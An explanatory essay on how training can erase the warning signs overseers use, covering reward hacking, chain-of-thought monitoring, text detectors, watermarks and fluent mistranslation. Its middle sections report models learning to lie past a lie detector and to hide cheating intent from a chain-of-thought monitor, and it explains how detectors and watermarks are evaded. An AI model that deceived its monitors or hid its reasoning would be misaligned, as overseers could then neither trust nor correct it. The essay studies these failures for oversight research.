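# When training removes the signs that overseers rely on

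## How training can remove the signs that overseers look for

Large language models are programs that produce text. People use them to answer questions, translate, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. An overseer is a person or program that judges a model's behaviour and can act on that judgement, such as an editor who corrects machine translations or a second model that scans the first one's code for cheating. Overseers seldom have time to redo the work, so they depend on warning signs, which are observable features that suggest a fault is more likely. A clumsy sentence in a translation may mark a place where the software misread the original, and an "I'm not sure" may mark a guess. Other signs concern provenance, meaning where a text came from. For example, a stock phrase can suggest that a machine wrote it.

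Training changes these features along with the rest of the model. It can improve the model while removing the signs of its remaining faults.

### How developers train a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and builds its output one piece at a time. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to raise or lower a chosen quantity called the training objective.

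Developers begin with imitation learning. They feed the model an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to whatever actually came next. Along with good habits, the model picks up bad ones, such as the cheating, bias, deception and overconfidence listed in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Because this objective penalizes any departure from the example text, it reduces the features that distinguish machine text from human text, including any that overseers find useful.

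The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) distinguishes between using it to fit a language model's output to human preferences and using it to improve mathematics and code where a program can verify the result.

The standard way to train a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Having people rate every answer would be slow and expensive, so the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score predicting how people would rate it. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where R is the score. If A scores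 one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the main model to get high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, point out that this method rewards answers that look correct to the evaluator, whether or not they are.

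In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model only for its final result, without needing a human rater. The model might be rewarded when its answer matches the known solution or its code passes the tests. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Outcome-based training depends on verifiable answers, which *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) describes as a bottleneck. It also allows reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a model can write a program that passes its tests by simply returning the expected values.

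Reasoning models, which developers train largely in this way, write a long chain of thought before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why this text can be informative. The architecture behind nearly all leading models does a limited number of consecutive steps for each piece of text, so a long calculation has to pass through what the model has already written. On hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning must appear in the text, though nothing guarantees that all of it does or that a reader can follow it. Purely outcome-based training does not score the chain of thought, which changes only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. It may therefore contain things that a model would lose points for putting in the answer, such as a plan to cheat. When imitation and RLHF made up nearly all of training, people had written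 or judged almost everything that shaped the model. Korbak and colleagues warn that outcome-based rewards weaken this tie to human language and remove some of the pressure to keep the reasoning readable.

A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's reasoning or actions and flags misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, on coding tasks. They found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking far more effectively by reading the chain of thought than by reading actions and outputs alone.

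### Removing the fault or only its sign

When a warning sign becomes rarer after a round of training, the training may have removed the fault, in which case the overseer has lost nothing, or it may have removed only the sign. Often it does some of both, and overseers can't tell how much of each from the number of warnings.

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 answers from a model, and 200 are wrong. Of the wrong answers, 70% contain some sign of the error, such as a garbled phrase, and the reviewer checks every answer that has one. After the developer trains the model further, 150 answers are wrong, but only 20% of those show the sign.

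| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 150 |
| Share of wrong answers showing the sign | 70% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the reviewer catches | 140 | 30 |
| Wrong answers that escape | 60 | 120 |

Training reduces the model's mistakes from 200 to 150, which helps anyone who uses it without review. But the reviewer is worse off. If correct answers never show the sign, the share of wrong answers among those that pass review rises from about 7% before training to about 12% afterwards.

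The reviewer catches 110 fewer mistakes than before. If the sign had stayed as common among wrong answers, making 50 fewer mistakes would have reduced the catches by only 35. The other 75 lost catches are mistakes that the model still makes but that no longer carry the sign. The number of mistakes that escape the reviewer is W × (1 − s), where W is the number of wrong answers and s is the share of them with the sign. With s at 20%, training would have had to cut the total number of mistakes to 75 to keep the number that escape from rising. A developer who looks only at the catches sees a fall of almost four-fifths and may think errors fell by as much, when they fell by a quarter. Checking a sample of the unflagged answers by some other means would reveal the difference.

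Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, described the same mixture in 2022, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Yudkowsky wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect. Cundy and Gleave ran an experiment on how much of each it selects for.

Their dataset contains about 65,000 exchanges in which a prompt supplies some facts and the model can either report them truthfully or contradict them. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which then helped to label the rest. A truthful response scored 1 point, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. Lying without setting off the detector therefore scored highest, and some models learned to do it. Under GRPO, the deception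 rate could exceed 85%. But GRPO also produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was strong enough. A different algorithm, which learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs instead of answers the model generates during training, kept deception under 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

The models in this experiment had already been trained for honesty, which may have made the honest outcome easier to reach, and lies that contradict the prompt are unusually clear. Still, the same incentive to deceive led to honesty in some runs and evasion in others. Knowing that a developer trained a model against a detector is therefore not enough to tell whether the model became honest or learned to evade the detector.

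### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists ran into a version of this problem in the 1970s. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Goodhart's law first appeared in a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had begun to steer the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to target the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and other disturbances of those years would have weakened them anyway, but he noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He concluded that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous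 aside, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's restatement from 1997. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that it loses the point. Temperature remains a good measure when a thermostat targets it, and the number of smallpox cases was a good measure for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox. Goodhart's problem arises when people target a proxy, something that has merely moved together with the thing they care about. Writers on AI use the name more loosely. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply it to any metric that people optimise until further optimisation is useless or harmful. The older wording fits warning signs better, because a garbled phrase matters to a reviewer mainly because of the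 mistakes it has tended to accompany.

Goodhart later applied his law to machine learning. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse people who know the formula that will score them, as a credit applicant might, and who can alter their data at a cost. The more weight the formula gives an item, the stronger their incentive to alter it. With quadratic costs, altering an item inflates the score by β²/c, where β is the item's weight and c sets how costly it is to alter. A statistician who knows the costs can subtract this bias in advance and predict as well as before. Overseers of language models don't know these costs, so they can't use the correction in that form.

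The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in the same decade, based on his work on evaluating social programmes. The more officials rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track. In one of his examples, from Texarkana, contractors gave schoolchildren extra lessons and were paid according to the children's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped showing what the children knew, and the lessons got worse. Campbell's law therefore covers damage to the activity itself as well as the breakdown of a statistical relationship, which was Goodhart's concern.

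Central banks chose their targets, and the Texarkana contracts specified a test. In the training of language models, the measure that degrades may be one the developer never meant to optimise. It is enough for the sign to be correlated, across the model's outputs, with whatever the developer does reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the arithmetic. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, for instance 1 if it contains a garbled phrase and 0 if it does not. Let ω be the probability of that answer after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

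ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is positive when training favours answers that have the trait and negative when it favours answers that lack it. The last term covers changes in the trait score of the same answer, so it is zero for any trait that depends only on the text. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait becomes more or less common under natural selection.

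Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct, not on whether it followed the suggestion. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half of the time still followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. In a simpler simulation, in which the researchers set the correlations by hand, traits correlated with poor answers declined even though the reward did not depend on them.

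The equation helps show when the loss of a warning sign is harmful. A sign is more common in faulty answers, so a reward that favours good answers will make it rarer, which is harmless because the faults become rarer too. The harm comes when the reward also favours faulty answers without the sign over faulty answers with it, as it does when a rater cannot tell right from wrong but dislikes garbled phrases. However, calculating ω requires the model's probabilities from both before and after the step, so the equation accounts for a change after it happens and does not by itself predict which signs a new training run will remove.

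### Why a sign kept out of training lasts longer

Machine learning developers have long guarded against misleading scores by setting part of their data aside, training on the rest and testing the model on the part it has not seen. A high score on the training data may mean only that the model has memorised it. The held-out score is better evidence because the parameters were not adjusted to fit those answers. Similarly, if the developer neither rewards nor penalises a warning sign, or anything close to it, training is less likely to remove the sign from a faulty model. Campbell noticed something comparable in Chicago, where people distrusted the vote counts despite elaborate safeguards but trusted the census, which had few. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had yet used the census for political decisions.

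MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives a numerical example. A developer has 100 AI systems, each the product of a different training idea. Ten are aligned and 90 are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. A test passes 90% of the aligned systems and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only at the end and discards the systems that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned systems remain, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead makes the test part of the training objective, and a small change in parameters is enough for a misaligned system to pass, almost all the systems pass and the chance falls back to around 10%. MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% figure is a judgement about how training would go, whereas the 50% follows from the set-up.

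The calculation's assumptions are generous. If only 1% of systems are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, keeping the test out of training raises the chance that the chosen system is aligned from 1% to about 2%. The calculation also treats the training ideas as independent, but in practice they may mostly succeed or mostly fail together. Developers also rarely discard a failed model and start again at random. They use the test results to decide what to try next, so the test still influences training a little.

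Because of this danger, Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or the tool used to inspect that method. The best-known evidence for this rule comes from Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model for what its chain of thought revealed and found that it kept cheating but hid its intent. The rule is hard to follow completely. Baker and colleagues warned that even fixing the flaws a monitor finds in a training environment might favour cheating that the monitor cannot find, although they had no evidence of this happening.

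*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that holding a test back is not always the better choice. When a system passes a test, the odds that it is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely an aligned system is to pass than a misaligned one. In MacDermott's example, the starting odds are 1:9 and the multiplier is 9, so a system that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test may reduce the multiplier to 1, which makes the test worthless. But if the same training raises the starting odds above 1:1, the developer still has a better chance of getting an aligned system than if it had held the test back. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, some models were honest after training with a detector in the loop.

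The reply also explains why a test can lose value even without training on it. Text from the internet may contain demonstrations of the test, or the main objective may already include something similar. A model may also fail to get around the test early in training but do so easily later, once it is more capable.

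## Text trained to read like human writing, and the search for its origin

Detectors of machine-written text are an example of a test that can lose its value even if no one uses it in training. A detector can rely only on differences between machine and human writing, and training a model to imitate human writing reduces these differences, even when the developer isn't trying to hide anything.

People have reasons to check whether a machine wrote a text, even though machine origin is not a fault in itself. A teacher wants to know whether an essay shows what the student understands, and a shopper wants to know whether reviews came from fifty customers or one program. The chat models most people use have been easier to recognise than the base models they were built from, at least for readers who know what to look for and programs built to detect machine text. This runs against the mathematical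 expectation that detection should get steadily harder as models get better at imitating human writing.

### How imitation brings the two sources together

Suppose that people produce each possible text x with probability H(x), and that a language model produces it with probability M(x). Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, sets out what training does to the gap between them. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and learning to predict the next token of human text is equivalent to reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

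KL = Σ H(x) log( H(x) / M(x) )

The divergence is zero when the two sources are identical and positive otherwise. It equals the model's average loss on human text minus the entropy of human writing. Training cannot change that entropy, so any reduction in the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount.

The limits of detection depend on another measure, the total variation distance (TV). For any set of texts, such as all those containing the word "tapestry", two sources may differ in how often they produce a member of the set. TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. The difference for any one set is therefore a minimum for TV. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found "tapestry" in 23% of the passages that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for them, and the model used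 the word about 155 times as often as people did. Hardly any of the human passages can have contained it, so the TV between the two sources is above 0.2.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

If training reduces the divergence to 0.02, for example, TV can be at most 0.1. Ganie concludes that perfect detection becomes impossible as the model's distribution converges on the human one.

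That condition is more demanding than it sounds, because the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token. If the divergence averages only 0.01 per token, it totals 3 over 300 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.22 on TV. That bound is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. For the inequality to guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 over 300 tokens, the average would have to be below 0.00007. A model can therefore predict human writing very well word by word and still produce text that is recognisable over a page.

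### The best that any detector can do

A detector gives each text a score, and its user flags every text that scores above some threshold. The flagged texts are a set like any other. By the definition of TV, the share of machine texts in it can exceed the share of human texts in it by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUROC, a common measure of a detector's quality. The AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For any detector,

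AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula averages the highest detection rate that TV allows at each false-alarm rate, over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. With a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
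| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters more to anyone who might accuse a student. Even with a respectable AUROC of 0.875, a teacher who tolerates only 1% false alarms would miss at least 49% of the machine-written essays. Catching 90% of them at that false-alarm rate would require a TV of at least 0.89 between the two sources.

The bound is a theorem and holds for any two sources. The claim that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that more advanced models come closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with two small experiments. One used artificial sequences of three tokens. The other used four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the researchers had to collapse its vocabulary into five groups to estimate TV. In both experiments, TV fell as the models grew. But these models had been trained only to imitate their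 training data, not to be assistants.

### More text separates the sources again

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but object to judging a source by a single text. A suspicious social media account may have hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between collections of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, provided the two sources differ at all. Their theorem shows that the number of texts needed to reach a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV². If a better model reduces TV from 0.1 to 0.01, the detector needs about 100 times as many texts.

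Suppose machine posts and human posts differ only in one feature, which appears in 55% of the machine posts and 45% of the human ones. TV is then 0.1, and a detector that sees one post is wrong 45% of the time. If it sees 100 posts from one account and flags the account when more than half have the feature, it is wrong about 16% of the time, and with 400 posts, about 2%.

Chakraborty and colleagues saw a similar effect with real text. When a simple classifier received two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Sentences within one essay depend on each other, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent posts. A second theorem shows that the detector needs more sentences when they are dependent.

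This reply helps a platform looking for automated accounts more than a teacher checking one essay. It also assumes that each source is entirely human or entirely machine, but many people write some of their text and generate the rest.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, September 2026) reexamines the same mathematics and finds no contradiction between the two results. One describes what happens when the sources move closer together, and the other describes how far extra evidence can improve detection while some distance remains. Schnell starts from a simpler formula, in which the lowest average error any detector can achieve is ½(1 − TV) if human and machine texts are equally common. More text can't make the best detector worse, but whether its error shrinks towards zero depends on how the two sources differ over longer stretches.

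Schnell mainly objects to the idea of a single human source. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language produce different distributions of text. Model output also varies with the version, the prompt and any later editing. A detector may separate one pair of sources almost perfectly and fail on an untested pair. Schnell cites a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained machine-written wording. The detectors were partly measuring how predictable the words were, and people with a smaller vocabulary also write predictably. Another team built detectors specifically for essays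 from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardised test, and reported almost perfect results, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers.

Even a good detector's flags can be mostly wrong when machine text is rare. In Schnell's example, a detector flags 95% of machine-written essays and 5% of human ones. If 100 essays out of 10,000 are machine-written, it flags 95 of those and 495 of the others, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are machine-written, 95% of its flags are correct. A teacher who doesn't know how common machine-written essays are can't tell which case applies. Schnell suggests gathering new evidence, for instance by asking the student to explain the argument or extend it to a new case.

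### Chat models have a style of their own

The theory treats the model as an imitator, but most people read text from chat models, which have been trained further. Reinhart and colleagues measured how that further training changes style. They took thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and gave six models the first 500 or so words of each. They asked the models to write 500 more words in the same style, then compared the results with how the original text continued.

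Researchers counted 66 features of grammar and style in human and machine texts. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3, trained only by imitation learning, used these features at close to human rates. The versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions differed much more from human rates. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at 5.3 times the human rate. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. A classifier that used only the 66 features misclassified 4.2% of the machine texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as machine-written.

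Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, found an even larger difference with commercial detectors. They gave base models and their further-trained counterparts the same human-written openings and kept continuations of similar length. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the texts from the further-trained models but only 9.2% of those from the base models. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

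Some of this gap may arise because detector makers have more reason to study the output of chat models, which students and spammers use, than that of base models, which few people use. But other evidence also suggests that base models' text is closer to human writing. Anand and colleagues also compared the texts with a large collection of writing from before 2023, and the base models' texts shared longer runs of words with it than the chat models' did. Reinhart and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, including the base models. A simple classifier was right about 75% of the time on the Llama base models and typically more than 90% of the time on the chat models. A more flexible one did much better on the base models, so their text also contained traces of its origin, in combinations of features.

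The likely reason is that the later stages of training have a different target. Imitation learning penalises a model for giving a low probability to any of the ways people write. RLHF and training on example answers favour a narrow range of polished responses, and do not penalise a model for always writing within that range. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these two methods contributes in commercial models, because developers publish too little about their training.

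Newer models also seem to write with less variety. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compares news text from two generations of models with *New York Times* articles from two different years. The human articles changed little, but the newer models, which had instruction training, used a narrower range of grammar and especially vocabulary than the older models, which had none. The generations also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that instruction training caused the change. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that some recent base models may have learned from other models' output as well as from human writing, and it treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example of a model that imitates people.

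Asking a chat model to write differently removes only part of its style. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models by having them reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the manner of particular users. At first, a classifier trained to separate the replies from human ones was at least 85% accurate for every model. After the researchers tried a range of methods to make the replies more human, it was still 70–80% accurate. The replies that looked most human also differed more in meaning from what the real user had written. Most of these models were small, but a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters did no better.

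*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models, including GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2. Researchers asked six of them to write reviews in individual people's styles, and each model's reviews formed a separate cluster on a map of writing style. The mapping technique preserves which reviews are close together better than it preserves the distances between them, so the clusters are better evidence that the models differ from one another than of how far each is from human writing.

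Developers have therefore added a sign of machine origin by accident, while training for something else, and they could remove it the same way. Keeping the model's frequent use of "tapestry" is not part of the training objective, so a new set of example answers or a change in raters' tastes might get rid of it.

### Who notices the traces

Most readers miss the signs that a model has written or altered a text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants made 856 judgements about whether a model had altered a post. They were right 49.1% of the time, or 56.5% excluding "don't know" answers. They recognised 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the altered ones, largely because they tended to assume that a person had written each post. Telling the model not to sound like AI did not clearly make its posts harder to detect. The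 posts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote under that instruction tied for the most often detected, at 52.6%.

Other studies have had similar results. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers of news gave human and machine texts almost the same ratings for likely origin, with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Readers got better over their first 15 to 20 judgements and worse after about 30, when they seem to have tired and begun to call more of the texts fake. Professional experience with student writing does not help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones.

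Experience with language models makes readers much better at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paired 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines with machine-written articles on the same subjects. Four readers who seldom used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 56.7% of the machine articles in a first batch, but they also flagged about half of the human ones. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used models for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. The researchers compared this vote with automatic detectors, both on all the articles and on the hardest set, in which OpenAI's o1-pro was instructed to write more like a person.

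| | Machine articles caught | Human articles flagged | Machine articles caught in the hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five experienced readers | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% | 46.7% |
| Binoculars | 66.7% | 1.3% | 6.7% |

These results show that the traces were detectable even in text written to hide them, but the samples were too small to give precise error rates. The hardest set contained only 30 machine articles, and zero mistakes on 150 human articles is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. In a school where few students cheat, that rate could mean that many of the students flagged are innocent. The models also date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

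One of the five readers treated informal writing as a sign of a human author, and caught between 87% and 100% of the machine articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That sign stopped working when the researchers switched to o1-pro, a new reasoning model that could write informally. The reader caught 16.7% of its articles, and then none of those in the hardest set. The other four used a wider mix of signs, including stock vocabulary, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, and kept most of their accuracy. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do, while the inexperienced readers believed the reverse.

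Training a model further to imitate human writing can remove the signs that ordinary readers use to recognise machine text. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people sorting tweets into human and machine-written were right 61.2% of the time with an ordinary model and 53.9% of the time after it was fine-tuned. Pagan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did little to stop a trained classifier from detecting machine text, and sometimes made detection easier. Both results can hold because a classifier can add up many small differences that no reader would notice. An organisation that can run a good classifier on plenty of text may therefore be able to detect machine writing long after individual readers cannot.

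### Watermarks put a sign back on purpose

Since the accidental traces may disappear, some developers and lawmakers want models to mark their text deliberately, much as some researchers want to keep models' reasoning readable. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but a program can detect. In Schnell's terms, it moves the distribution of machine text further from that of human writing.

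Sadasivan and colleagues describe the best-known method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the model writes each token, a pseudo-random generator sorts the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The sorting depends on the preceding token and a secret, so the lists change at every step. The software then makes the green tokens slightly more likely, and the model picks its next token as usual. Someone who knows the secret can later recreate the lists and count the green tokens without the model.

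People know nothing of the lists, so if half of the vocabulary is green at each step, about half of the tokens in a human text will be green by chance. The test measures how far a text departs from this. With G green tokens out of T, and a share γ of the vocabulary on the green list,

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and 130 of them are green, where chance would give about 100. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 texts without the watermark would score that high by chance. Watermarks have a large advantage over style detectors because their false-alarm rate follows from the design of the test, so it depends much less on whether the writer is a novelist or is writing in a second language. In one test on news articles, the method caught 99.8% of machine texts with 1% false alarms.

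The signal weakens quickly in short texts. If a text has only 40 tokens and 65% of them are green, as in the example, z falls to 1.9, and several in every hundred human texts would score as high. A stronger boost would help, but it would also make the model choose worse-fitting words more often. When only one continuation is right, as in a quotation or many lines of code, the boost either changes nothing or causes a mistake.

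Rewording also weakens a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that the chance of detecting a reworded text is at most the false-alarm rate on human text plus the TV between the reworded text and human writing. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and that TV is 0.1, the detector catches no more than 11% of such texts. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) respond in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* that rewording has only diluted the watermark in experiments, so a detector could still find it given enough text. As before, that helps when one source has produced a lot of text. People can also learn a watermark's pattern from many samples and counterfeit it, which would make a detector flag human writing that carries the counterfeit.

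Unlike a stock phrase, a watermark is not gradually removed by further training, because the software adds it while the model writes. But anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip that step. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that watermarks can prevent misuse only if all the major models carry them, because otherwise a person who wants to avoid detection can choose a model without one. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

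### The legal duty to mark machine text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026.

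According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change the substance of its transparency rules, including this duty. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that Article 50 contains four separate duties, which also cover interactive systems and deepfakes, and that the European Commission published its final guidelines on them on 20 July 2026.

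Article 50(2) requires marking that is as effective and reliable as technically feasible, but it leaves the choice of technique open, so providers don't have to use a green list. It exempts systems that only help with standard editing. Readers need a program to detect a machine-readable mark. The Act can make unmarked output from large, law-abiding providers rarer, but it can't ensure that a mark survives rewording or that every open model marks its output.

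California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text. As amended in 2025, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and offer the public a free tool for detecting it.

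## Fluent translations and papers whose mistakes no longer show

Even a label that perfectly identified machine-written text would not show whether the text is right. Readers who can't check the content often judge it by the prose. A traveller distrusts a garbled translation, and a journal editor may take careless writing as a sign of careless research. Researchers have studied how well this shortcut works in machine translation and scientific papers, where software has made good prose easy to produce.

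### Fluency and adequacy

A fluent translation is well formed in the reader's language, and an adequate one keeps the original's meaning. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, give the example of a Spanish sentence meaning "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages", translated into English as "Write letters and signs of many languages." The English is grammatical, but the meaning has changed. Anyone who reads English can judge the fluency of an English translation, but judging its adequacy also requires knowing what the original says.

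Until Google launched a neural system in 2016, its statistical translation software assembled sentences from translated phrases, and its mistakes often showed up as broken syntax or untranslated words. A neural system generates text much as a language model does, while also drawing on the source text. It learns by imitating human translations, so it learns both what good English looks like and what the source means. If its training data contained little that resembles the source, it may get the meaning wrong and still write a smooth sentence. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, note that neural systems were more fluent than their predecessors but sometimes wrote fluent text unrelated to the source when they had too little training data or the subject was unfamiliar.

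Bayes' rule shows how fluency can make up for a wrong meaning. If x is the original and y is a translation,

log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) measures a translation's accuracy by p(x|y), the probability of the original x given the translation y, and its fluency by p(y), the probability of the translation on its own. For a given original, the probability of a translation, p(y|x), is proportional to the product of the two. Suppose a faithful translation scores four times as high on accuracy as a misleading one, but the misleading one scores six times as high on fluency. The model then gives the misleading translation 1.5 times the probability of the faithful one.

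The same paper finds that among translations of a single passage, the more fluent ones tend to be less accurate. Across different passages, evaluators had found a strong positive correlation between fluency and accuracy, probably because easy passages come out both fluent and accurate. Fluency can help an editor find the passages that a system translated badly, but it is a poor guide to which of several translations of one passage is right.

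### What readers and editors missed

Martindale and Carpuat tested how disfluent translations and fluent but misleading ones affect trust. They showed 89 American adults five machine translations of news, each followed by a human translation for comparison. Four of the five were good and the same for everyone. The fourth one shown was good for one group, disfluent for another, and fluent but misleading for the third. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation. It fell by only 0.21 after the misleading one, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw only good translations. The researchers had expected the misleading translation to reduce trust more.

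This was a pilot study with one example of each error. The researchers did not check whether readers understood the human translation, so some may never have noticed that the machine had misled them. The disfluent passage also deserved some distrust, since half of the readers who had understood all the good translations got its meaning wrong. Misleading translations made up only about 1% of the segments submitted to a 2016 competition, but a single one can do serious harm. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

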